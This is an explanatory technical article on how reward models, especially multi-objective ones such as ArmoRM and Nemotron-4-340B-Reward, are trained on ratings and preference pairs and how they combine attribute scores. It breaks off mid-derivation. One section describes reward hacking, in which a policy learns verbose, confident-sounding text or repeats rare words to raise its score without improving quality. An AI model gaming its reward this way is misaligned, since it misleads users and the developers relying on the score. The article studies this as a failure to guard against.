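# Multi-objective reward models and their biases when ranking language model responses

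## What a reward model is and how it ranks responses

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score meant to predict how highly people would rate the response. Chatbot developers use these scores because nobody can write a formula for a good response, but most people can tell which of two responses they prefer. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. Developers use the reward model to pick among the policy's responses, or to train the policy to write higher-scoring ones.

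Most reward models are single-score reward models, which output one number for each response. A multi-objective reward model scores each response on several named qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity, and combines those scores into one for ranking. Both kinds use the same data and the same few pieces of mathematics.

### From a comparison to a score

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes several answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in physics. Two of them serve as a running example here. Answer A is a single, correct sentence stating that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Answer B wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and adds a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

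A person who knows some physics reads both and picks A. The record of that choice, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, one response labeled as chosen and one labeled as rejected. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected such records for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

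To build the reward model, developers take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number. Training then needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

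$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks A. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 95% when A scores 3 points higher.

The training loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. If the person had picked B instead, the same scores would give a loss of about 1.31. Training adjusts the model over many thousands of pairs to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

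The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities or the ranking. If both answers get 5 extra points, they score 7.0 and 6.0, but the gap is still 1, the probability is 73%, and A ranks above B. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores in this way so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and that Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine it. If an answer about the cat scores 2.0 and an answer about tax law scores 1.5, the first therefore isn't necessarily better. This doesn't matter when choosing between answers to one prompt, but it does when somebody pools responses to many prompts and keeps those with the highest scores.

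InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of these labelers' choices. The models predicted the same labelers' choices with 72% accuracy, and those of labelers left out of training with 70%. This is respectable, since it is about as well as one labeler predicts another, but the labelers' disagreement also means that the preferences the models learn from are noisy.

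According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula also assumes that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that a single number determines them, that only the difference in scores matters, and that comparisons are independent and unaffected by who did the labeling. Real preferences often break these assumptions, which the guide gives as a reason for multi-dimensional reward models. That reason is weaker for models that merge their outputs into a combined score, because their rankings for a given prompt are transitive even if the labelers' preferences were not.

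### Ratings and comparisons

A person can also give each response an absolute rating, which is a grade for that response alone on a fixed scale, commonly five steps from very poor to excellent. A reward model can learn to predict these ratings directly by minimizing the squared difference between its output and the rating. This also fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, since the average score for a prompt now has to match the average rating.

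Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes comparisons as the common practice and ratings mostly as extra information. Researchers had reasons to avoid ratings, because they are noisy, one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and grading takes more thought than choosing. Where ratings exist, developers have often converted them into pairs. With UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated responses, they paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a random lower-rated one.

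Converting ratings into pairwise labels discards information. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced the reward model ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, where they note that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. The label records only which response won, so the standard loss does not require a wider score gap between a very poor answer and an excellent one than between a poor answer and a mediocre one.

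*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm working only from win-or-lose labels can pick the most preferred model in every case, because the labels do not record how much each win is worth. For example, one model might remove a dangerous error from a medical answer, an improvement worth 100 on some scale of value, while another polishes the wording of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model has two wins to the first model's one, even though its improvements are worth far less in total.

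Bradley-Terry scores don't reliably recover the missing preference strengths, because a response that wins 95% of the time may be only slightly better. Nearly everyone will pick a text without an obvious spelling error over the same text with one, and nearly everyone will pick sound medical advice over dangerous advice, though the second choice matters more. Most datasets also have only one comparison for each pair, which is too few to estimate a win rate. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labelers how much they would pay for the better response, and collected more than 25,000 answers.

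Their theorem, however, concerns trade-offs between prompts. For ranking two answers to the same prompt, a direct comparison may well be better, because ratings lose information too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate both responses to a prompt and then say which was better and by how much, with no option to call a tie. The annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, because a five-step scale is too coarse to capture the difference.

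Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used the same data to test whether strength of preference helps training. They multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly people preferred the winner. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of nearly 3,000 response pairs, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. A different loss that required a wider score gap for stronger preferences left accuracy at 91.5%. Training on helpfulness ratings alone gave 93.0%, and training on ratings first and weighted pairs afterwards gave 93.7%. These are small differences on a single benchmark, but they suggest that ratings and preferences complement each other.

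*When Less Is More* (2025), a statistical study of paired comparisons, shows that reducing graded comparisons to plain wins and losses can improve the estimate of the true ranking. Discarding the strength of a preference is a loss when the goal is to weigh one prompt against another, but it can be harmless or even useful when the goal is only to order the responses to a single prompt correctly.

### What developers do with the scores

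The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert, four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the developer keeps the first. The policy does not change unless the developer then fine-tunes it on the selected responses, which is called rejection sampling.

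Scores can also produce training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The developer samples several responses, labels a high-scoring one as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

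where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with log-ratios of probabilities in place of scores. It falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, receives their scores, and shifts toward those that score well. Without a constraint, it can drift toward poor text that scores high, so developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For a single response $y$ with score $r$, training maximizes $r - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. If a response scores 2.0, the policy is 148 times as likely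 as the reference model to write it, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is 1.5. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of control in 2026.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. In theory, the best policy under the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r/\beta}$. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt doesn't change these probabilities, but doubling the gaps does. An error that stretches the gaps without changing any ranking can therefore alter a policy trained on the scores without affecting which response best-of-n picks.

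### When the score and the quality come apart

Liu and colleagues report the scores that an existing reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave to the answers about the cat. The correct answer, A, got 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" got 4.47. Answer B, which makes the same mistake and adds the clause about paradox, got 4.66. The factual error lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. Best-of-n over these three would return B, which is the longest answer and is wrong.

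That example covers only one prompt and one model, but it shows reward bias, which is a dependence of the score on a feature, such as length, that does not make the response better. Optimizing a policy against the score can then lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Lambert gives as examples verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare words that happen to score well. Typically, the score keeps climbing during training while actual quality rises for a while and then falls. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones, because the policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

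Length is hard to classify because a longer answer is sometimes better. In one of the comparisons collected by Whitfill and Slocum, the prompt is "What are some common data structures?" The preferred response lists and explains several, while the other is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. A reward model should score the longer response higher, and the labelers' stated willingness to pay was accordingly large. A correlation between length and score across a dataset mixes cases like this one with cases like the cat, so the correlation alone cannot establish a bias. Establishing one requires comparing responses that differ in length but not in substance, and someone must still decide whether an added explanation counts as substance.

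The people who label the data may themselves favor long answers, and Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that enter through preference data. A reward model that learned this preference has predicted its labelers correctly, but it is still biased in the sense used here if the extra words do not help the reader.

### Why researchers wanted separate scores

A developer cannot tell from a single score, such as 4.66, why a response received it or which kind of case it is. Wang, Xiong and colleagues made this their argument for multi-objective reward models and illustrated it with a hypothetical case. If a response scores well, and the score breaks down into 40% for helpfulness and 60% for length, the developer can see that the reward model may be rewarding verbosity. The developer can then change the weights so that helpfulness makes up 100% of the score.

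ArmoRM is a multi-objective reward model with 19 attribute heads, which are output layers that each predict a response's rating on one named quality. A small gating network uses the prompt to set each attribute's weight in the combined score. Safety, for example, should have a large weight when the prompt invites a dangerous answer and very little when it is a math problem.

The 40/60 case assumes that the helpfulness score measures only helpfulness. If the people or models that rated the training data gave longer answers higher marks for helpfulness, the helpfulness head will have learned some of that preference, and setting its weight to 100% won't fully remove it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's attribute scores correlated strongly with its verbosity score, and they had to correct for this before combining the scores.

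## How attribute heads are trained to score a response

An attribute head learns from absolute ratings given by people or by a language model used in their place. It sits on top of a large language model, called the backbone, and its only input is the backbone's internal representation of the text. What the head measures therefore depends on the raters, their instructions, and the information in that representation.

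### The ratings

Two of the main sets of human ratings come from the chipmaker NVIDIA. For the first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used a single language model to generate four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. About 200 raters in the United States graded the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 responses remained. One rater graded each response, independently of the other responses. Grading responses independently keeps the work manageable, since four responses need four sets of grades but six pairwise comparisons, and ten responses need ten sets of grades but 45 comparisons.

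One rater per response was too few, so for the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 raters and had at least three grade each response. If their helpfulness grades differed by more than 2 points, two more raters graded the response. The researchers kept the three grades that agreed best, and dropped a prompt if those grades were still more than 2 points apart for either of its responses. They discarded about half the annotations, which left 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

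The HelpSteer2 raters also graded the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because this made them more careful about the gap between the two grades. Their ratings are therefore not fully absolute. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated that differences between prompts' average grades account for 24% of the variation in helpfulness grades in HelpSteer and 2% in HelpSteer2. Grading in pairs may explain the difference, but the datasets also had different raters, and their responses came from different models.

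The instructions for verbosity show what a rater had to decide:

| Grade | Verbosity in the HelpSteer2 guide |
|---|---|
| 0 | As concise as possible, with nothing beyond what the prompt requested |
| 1 | On the short side, but some words or details could still go |
| 2 | Average length for what the prompt asks |
| 3 | On the long side, but not yet fully detailed or rambling |
| 4 | Particularly long, wordy or full of extra detail for this prompt |

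Every grade is relative to the prompt, so two responses of equal length can get different grades. In one of the guide's examples, the user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments. The response "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness. A full sentence with the same content gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness, though both responses get 4 for correctness. Under the guide, raters must also ignore whether the length comes from repetition or from insightful detail. A verbosity head trained on these grades is therefore trained to score length relative to the prompt, whether or not the extra text is useful.

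In UltraFeedback, the other large source, the ratings come from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 instead of people. GPT-4 graded each response against written rubrics for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gave an overall score. This is much cheaper than human rating, and the version that Wang, Xiong and colleagues used for their reward model ArmoRM has about 240,000 examples, nearly seven times as many as their copy of HelpSteer. The HelpSteer researchers avoided GPT-4 ratings, partly because OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competing models, and partly because nobody clearly understood GPT-4's biases as a rater. The second concern matters more for what a head learns, because any habit of GPT-4's can recur throughout the dataset, while the habits of a thousand human raters partly cancel out.

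### From ratings to a trained head

One training example consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a list $r$ of $k$ ratings, with $k = 5$ for HelpSteer2. The developer joins the prompt and the response into one text and runs it through the backbone, which produces a hidden state (a long list of numbers) for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training uses only the final layer's hidden state at the last token. In these models, each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole response.

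A linear layer then turns the hidden state into scores. The layer is a table of weights with one column, called an attribute head, for each attribute. To score correctness, the layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching weight in the correctness column and adds the results. The hidden state has 18,432 numbers in the 340-billion-parameter model described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), so five heads need only about 92,000 weights.

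Training minimizes the squared difference between the scores and the ratings:

$$\min_{\theta, W}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)} \left\| W^\top f_\theta(x \oplus y) - r \right\|^2$$

Here $x \oplus y$ is the joined text, $f_\theta$ is the backbone with parameters $\theta$, $W$ is the table of weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. Suppose raters gave the one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat 4 each for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, 2 for complexity and 0 for verbosity, and the heads predict 3.5, 3.0, 3.8, 2.2 and 1.0, respectively. The squared errors are 0.25, 1.00, 0.04, 0.04 and 1.00, which add up to 2.33. Correctness and verbosity account for 2.00 of this loss, so those two predictions get the largest corrections.

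Taking the score from a single position makes it sensitive to formatting that a user never sees. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski attached responses to unrelated prompts and found that scores dropped by more than 3 standard deviations for most of the reward models they tested. When they left out the marker that ends the text, so that the score came from a different last token, the drop shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use such a marker. Slightly wrong formatting can therefore make these models produce scores that barely depend on whether the response fits the prompt.

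Squared error also trains each head to predict the average rating that raters would give. If similar responses were rated 2, 3 and 4, the prediction with the lowest loss is 3. The head bases its estimate on whatever in the hidden state predicts the rating, including signs of length if the raters favored long answers. Adding a separate verbosity head doesn't prevent the helpfulness head from using length, because no term in the loss discourages the two heads from relying on the same features.

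NVIDIA reports that reward models with several attribute heads are better at separating helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length. It argues that a model trained to predict verbosity explicitly is less likely to score longer responses higher just for their length. A later test from the same company gives this little support. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a reward model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes, it ranked 92.4% of RewardBench's pairs correctly, slightly less than the 93.0% of their helpfulness-only model. RewardBench doesn't isolate length, so the extra heads may still help separate length from helpfulness.

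### How well raters agree

Raters agree much more on some attributes than on others. HelpSteer2 measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The weighted version penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 4-point gap counts 16 times as much as a 1-point gap. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski later estimated the reliability of a single rater by comparing one rater's grades with those of the others.

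| Attribute | Kappa, first collection | Kappa, final dataset | Reliability of one rater | Implied reliability of a three-rater average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The last column follows from the Spearman-Brown formula in test theory, which says that the average of three raters, each with reliability $\rho$, has reliability $3\rho/(1 + 2\rho)$. The formula applies only roughly to HelpSteer2, because its labels average the three grades that agreed best, and choosing grades for their agreement makes raters look more reliable. For helpfulness, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski get a single-rater reliability of 0.48 when they count all raters and 0.78 when they count only the three whose grades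 were kept. The final kappas call for the same caution, because they improved partly through discarding grades that disagreed, as well as through clearer instructions and the removal of careless raters.

Coherence comes last partly because nearly every response was coherent, with an average grade of 3.64 out of 4. When nearly all responses are clear, the remaining differences in grades mostly reflect differences between raters. A coherence head trained on such data will score almost everything near 3.6. It might still catch a garbled response, but it is unlikely to help much in ranking two competent ones.

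About 64% of the variation in complexity grades lies between prompts, since two answers to a question about contract law will both contain legal vocabulary. A complexity head can thus predict ratings fairly well from the topic, but this doesn't help it rank responses to the same prompt.

Random disagreement between raters doesn't bias a head, because squared error targets the average grade and independent mistakes cancel out over many examples. But it means the head needs more data, and it limits how closely the head's scores can match human grades in a test. A perfect coherence head would correlate at only about 0.51 with one rater's grades, which is the square root of 0.26. For correctness the limit is 0.79. A low correlation for coherence may therefore be due to a bad head or to unreliable human grades, and the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

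Mistakes that raters share are worse than individual ones because averaging doesn't remove them. If all three raters give a confident but wrong answer the same high grade for correctness, the head learns the error, and reliability figures can't reveal it because the raters agree perfectly.

Better labels do seem to improve reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B separately on each of their datasets. It scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, which has little more than half as many responses. Cleaner ratings probably explain much of the gain, but the HelpSteer2 responses also came from stronger and more varied models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

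### Two ways to build the heads

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which NVIDIA released in 2024, follows the formula above directly. NVIDIA added a linear output layer with five columns to a 340-billion-parameter language model, then trained the backbone and the new layer together on HelpSteer2. Training made two passes through the data with a very small learning rate, and NVIDIA kept the version with the lowest error on held-out ratings. Training the backbone lets it learn new features that help predict the ratings, but requires hardware that can train a model of that size.

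Training ArmoRM's attribute heads takes little computation. Wang, Xiong and colleagues started from a Llama-3 8B model that other researchers had already trained as a single-score reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. They froze its parameters, ran every response through it once and saved the hidden states. They then fitted the heads by linear regression from the hidden states to the ratings, using a CPU and Scikit-learn, a standard statistics library.

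| | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | ArmoRM, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Nemotron-4 340B, a base language model | Llama-3 8B, already trained as a single-score reward model |
| What training changes | Backbone and linear layer | Linear layer only |
| Attributes | 5 | 19 |
| Rating data | HelpSteer2, with human raters | 8 datasets, with both human and language model raters |

The 19 attributes come from datasets that rate different things on different scales. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback supply five each. Another five, including readability and style, come from a dataset of graded computer code, and BeaverTails, a safety dataset, supplies a single true-or-false label. Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled all the ratings linearly to a range of 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes separate. For example, ArmoRM has one helpfulness head for HelpSteer's human ratings and another for GPT-4's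 grades, because the human raters and GPT-4 followed different rubrics.

No response has all 19 ratings. A HelpSteer response has five, and the other 14 are missing. The researchers left the missing ratings out of the loss, which for one response becomes

$$\sum_{j \in O} \left( w_j^\top h - r_j \right)^2$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w_j$ is the column for attribute $j$, and $O$ is the set of attributes that somebody rated for that response. Since the backbone is frozen and the columns share no weights, this amounts to 19 separate regressions, each on the data that has its rating.

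This avoids inventing ratings, but it means each head is trained on only some kinds of prompt. The code-readability head, trained on graded code, will still output a score for a poem, even though the training data has no code-readability ratings for poems. ArmoRM relies on its gating network to give the head little weight on such prompts.

Freezing the backbone also limits what the heads can measure, because a linear layer can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. If the backbone gives a true and a false statement the same hidden state, every head will give them the same score. A linear head will also miss a difference that no weighted sum can pick out, such as when a feature counts in favor of one kind of answer and against another. ArmoRM's backbone learned its features by predicting which of two responses people prefer, so its training did not particularly encourage it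 to preserve distinctions that don't affect that choice.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues report that the single-score model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone scored 83.6% on RewardBench, while the finished ArmoRM scored 89.0%. This is close to the 89.3% that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored on the same version of the benchmark. The backbone's frozen hidden states evidently contained information that the original single output did not use. The improvement can't be attributed to the attribute heads alone, because the gating network was trained separately on ten sets of preference pairs.

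ArmoRM scored 76.8% and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 87.1% on the pairs that require telling a great response from a good one. The gap could come from Nemotron's larger backbone, from training that backbone together with the heads, or from the human ratings, but these results don't separate their effects.

### Newer kinds of head

A head can also predict how uncertain its score is. This is the idea behind URM, short for uncertainty-aware reward model, a family that includes the model that gave the wrong answer about the cat its highest score. Each attribute gets two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, which together describe a range of plausible ratings. A common loss for such heads is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, which for a rating $r$ is, up to a constant,

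$$\frac{(r - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

Suppose the head predicts a rating of 3 and the actual rating is 4. The loss is 1.31 if the predicted spread is 0.5, 0.50 if it is 1, and 0.82 if it is 2. The loss penalizes overconfidence most, but it also penalizes excessive caution, and it is lowest when the predicted spread matches the typical size of the error.

A developer could treat a high score with a wide spread as less reliable. But a spread learned this way mainly reflects how much the ratings of similar training responses varied, so it may not widen when a policy produces a kind of text absent from the training data, which is when a warning would be most useful. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B also trained on HelpSteer2, whose makers had already removed the responses that raters disagreed about most.

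Another option is to keep the backbone frozen and make the heads more powerful. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats et al., 2026) does this with IntelliReward, which scores the questions that peer reviewers ask about research papers. Experts marked 572 questions as good or bad on effort, evidence and grounding (whether the question engages with the paper's actual content). The backbone is the open-weight language model gpt-oss-20b. IntelliReward pools the hidden states of the last 50 tokens and passes the result to three separate heads, each a small transformer. Each head outputs a yes or a no, and the combined score is the number of yeses. Training took less than 30 minutes on one GPU.

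IntelliReward matched the experts' labels 72% of the time, averaged over the three attributes. Simpler feed-forward heads reached at most 67%, so the head's design mattered on this task. Training the backbone as well raised IntelliReward's accuracy only to 73%. This suggests that a more flexible head may be able to extract much of what a linear layer can't from a frozen backbone, although with so few labeled questions a gap of a point or two means little. Sharma and colleagues also compared IntelliReward with general-purpose models, the best of which, GPT-5, reached 53%. Several scored below 50% on yes-or-no labels, worse than chance, so beating them is weak evidence of quality. Because the combined score can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, many candidates will tie.

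Instead of training heads, developers can also ask a language model to grade a response on each item of a written rubric. The items serve as attributes, and developers can change one by editing a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new ratings. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback ratings this way, so the five ArmoRM heads trained on them in effect approximate GPT-4's rubric grades using less compute.

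Modrzejewski and Radzikowski turned a judge's answer into a finer score by averaging the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. A judge that puts 70% on a grade of 5 and 30% on a grade of 4 thus gives 4.7. For Anthropic's hosted models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, they instead asked for a helpfulness grade ten times and took the mean.

These judges tend to bunch their grades. The three open models in the test assigned the highest probability to a grade of 5 out of 5 for between 55% and 77% of HelpSteer2 responses. Even with ten samples, Sonnet gave tied scores to 36% of the HelpSteer response pairs it compared, and Haiku to 27%. On pairs without ties, both agreed with the human ratings about 75% of the time. The judges graded only overall helpfulness, and a rubric with several specific items might produce fewer ties.

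### Which models are in use

The 21 scorers that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested in late 2026 are the best recent evidence of which multi-objective reward models are in use. Three rely on attribute heads trained only on ratings: ArmoRM, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and a Mistral-7B model built for directional preference alignment. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and Qwen2.5-CascadeRL-RM-72B, combine rating regression with Bradley-Terry training. Ten are single-score models trained on preference pairs, including all those built on the newer Qwen3 backbones. The other six are five language model judges and a model trained on signs of user satisfaction.

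The list suggests that researchers who want an open, general-purpose model with attribute heads still use designs from 2024, but a list chosen for a research paper is a poor guide to what companies run internally. For their main analyses, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used only the helpfulness head of each of the three attribute models.

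## How attribute scores are combined into one ranking

A developer can rank responses with a single attribute head, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did with helpfulness, but then the other heads play no part. Using all of them requires a rule that turns the attribute scores into a combined score. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each attribute score $r_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

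$$s = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Doubling all the weights doubles every combined score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only their signs and relative sizes matter for ranking.

### Fixed weights

The simplest choice is equal weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues mention that developers who turned UltraFeedback's ratings into preference pairs sometimes ranked responses by the plain average of four attribute grades. For the two reward models trained on HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues searched for the best weights instead, and used the following ones on the RewardBench benchmark:

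| Attribute | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model | Standard deviation of the human ratings | 70B weight times standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

(The paper prints the 340B model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", which is probably a misprint for 0.3.)

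Both models give verbosity a negative weight, so if two responses get the same scores on everything else, the wordier one ranks lower. In the 70B model, one extra point of verbosity lowers the combined score by 0.4, as much as losing half a point of correctness. Complexity has a positive weight, however, so a response that gains a point on both verbosity and complexity scores 0.15 higher overall.

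A negative verbosity weight can arise in at least two ways. The other heads may score longer responses higher, and the negative weight offsets this. Or the chosen responses in RewardBench may be shorter than their other scores would predict. The weights alone are not enough to tell these apart. Verbosity and helpfulness ratings correlate at only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, so training on this dataset is unlikely to have given the helpfulness head a strong preference for length.

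The weights are also a poor guide to how much each attribute matters. An attribute affects the ranking only if responses differ on it, so the last column of the table is a better measure of influence than the weight. By that measure, correctness has more than three times the influence of coherence. This measure is still approximate, because a head's predictions usually vary less than the ratings it learned from. Helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other barely changes the ranking. The drop in the helpfulness weight from 0.65 to 0.3 between the two models may therefore matter little.

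Wang, Dong and colleagues appear to have tuned these weights on the same benchmark they used to report their results, so the test isn't completely independent of the tuning. Five weights are too few to fit nearly 3,000 response pairs individually, so this probably didn't inflate the accuracy by much.

When they used the 70B model to train policies, they ranked and rewarded responses with a different sum:

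$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

This formula leaves out complexity and verbosity. The combined score behind the benchmark result penalizes verbosity, but the one used in policy training has no explicit penalty for it. How a multi-objective reward model treats length therefore depends on the weights the developer chose for each use.

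### Weights that depend on the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid, which is why ArmoRM's gating network sets new ones for each prompt.

The gating network takes the backbone's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. This adds almost no computation, because the backbone has to process the prompt anyway. Three hidden layers, each with 1,024 units, turn that state into 19 numbers, one per attribute. A softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. If there were only three attributes and the numbers were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

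The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so all responses to one prompt get the same weights. A policy therefore can't raise its score by writing text that shifts the weights in its favor. The drawback is that if a prompt gives no hint of danger but the answer is dangerous, the safety head may score the answer very low and still have almost no weight.

To train the gating network, Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the backbone and the attribute heads and used preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss:

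$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here $R$ is the combined score and $\beta$ is a scaling factor that starts at 100 and is also adjusted during training. Scaling is needed because the attribute heads were trained on ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1, so combined scores differ only slightly. Without $\beta$, no choice of weights could produce a very confident prediction. A gap of 0.05 would correspond to a 51% chance that a person prefers the first response, compared with 99% when $\beta$ is 100. The ten training datasets contain about a million pairs, and training fits on a single GPU.

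This training finds weights that predict which response people or language models preferred. Nobody labels which attributes ought to matter for a prompt, and the learned weights can look odd. In ArmoRM's model card, the documentation published with the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues list the three largest final weights for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful":

| Attribute | Final weight |
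|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.109 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

The largest weight goes to a head trained on grades for computer code, although the prompt isn't about code. That head's output may well correlate with something useful in lists of synonyms, but its name doesn't explain the ranking. Although this is only one prompt, it is the developers' own demonstration, and it weakens the argument that a person can tell from the weights why a response scored well.

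Changing the weights from prompt to prompt can also raise or lower the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not penalize. In tests by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski on HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in ArmoRM's combined score, compared with 51% for its helpfulness head and almost none for the human ratings.

### Why ArmoRM needs a verbosity adjustment

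The verbosity weight in the table above is negative, but a softmax can't produce a negative number. This became a problem because most of ArmoRM's attribute scores rise with its verbosity score $v$. For any fixed set of weights $g_i$, the covariance of the combined score with verbosity is the weighted sum of the individual covariances:

$$\text{Cov}\Big(\sum_i g_i r_i,\; v\Big) = \sum_i g_i\, \text{Cov}(r_i, v)$$

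If every attribute with a nonzero weight has positive covariance with verbosity, the combined score does too, for any non-negative weights. Setting the weight of the verbosity head to zero doesn't change this.

The developers could have allowed negative weights, but then a prompt might get a negative weight on honesty or safety, and a response would gain from being less honest. They kept the softmax and adjusted each attribute score before weighting it:

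$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i v$$

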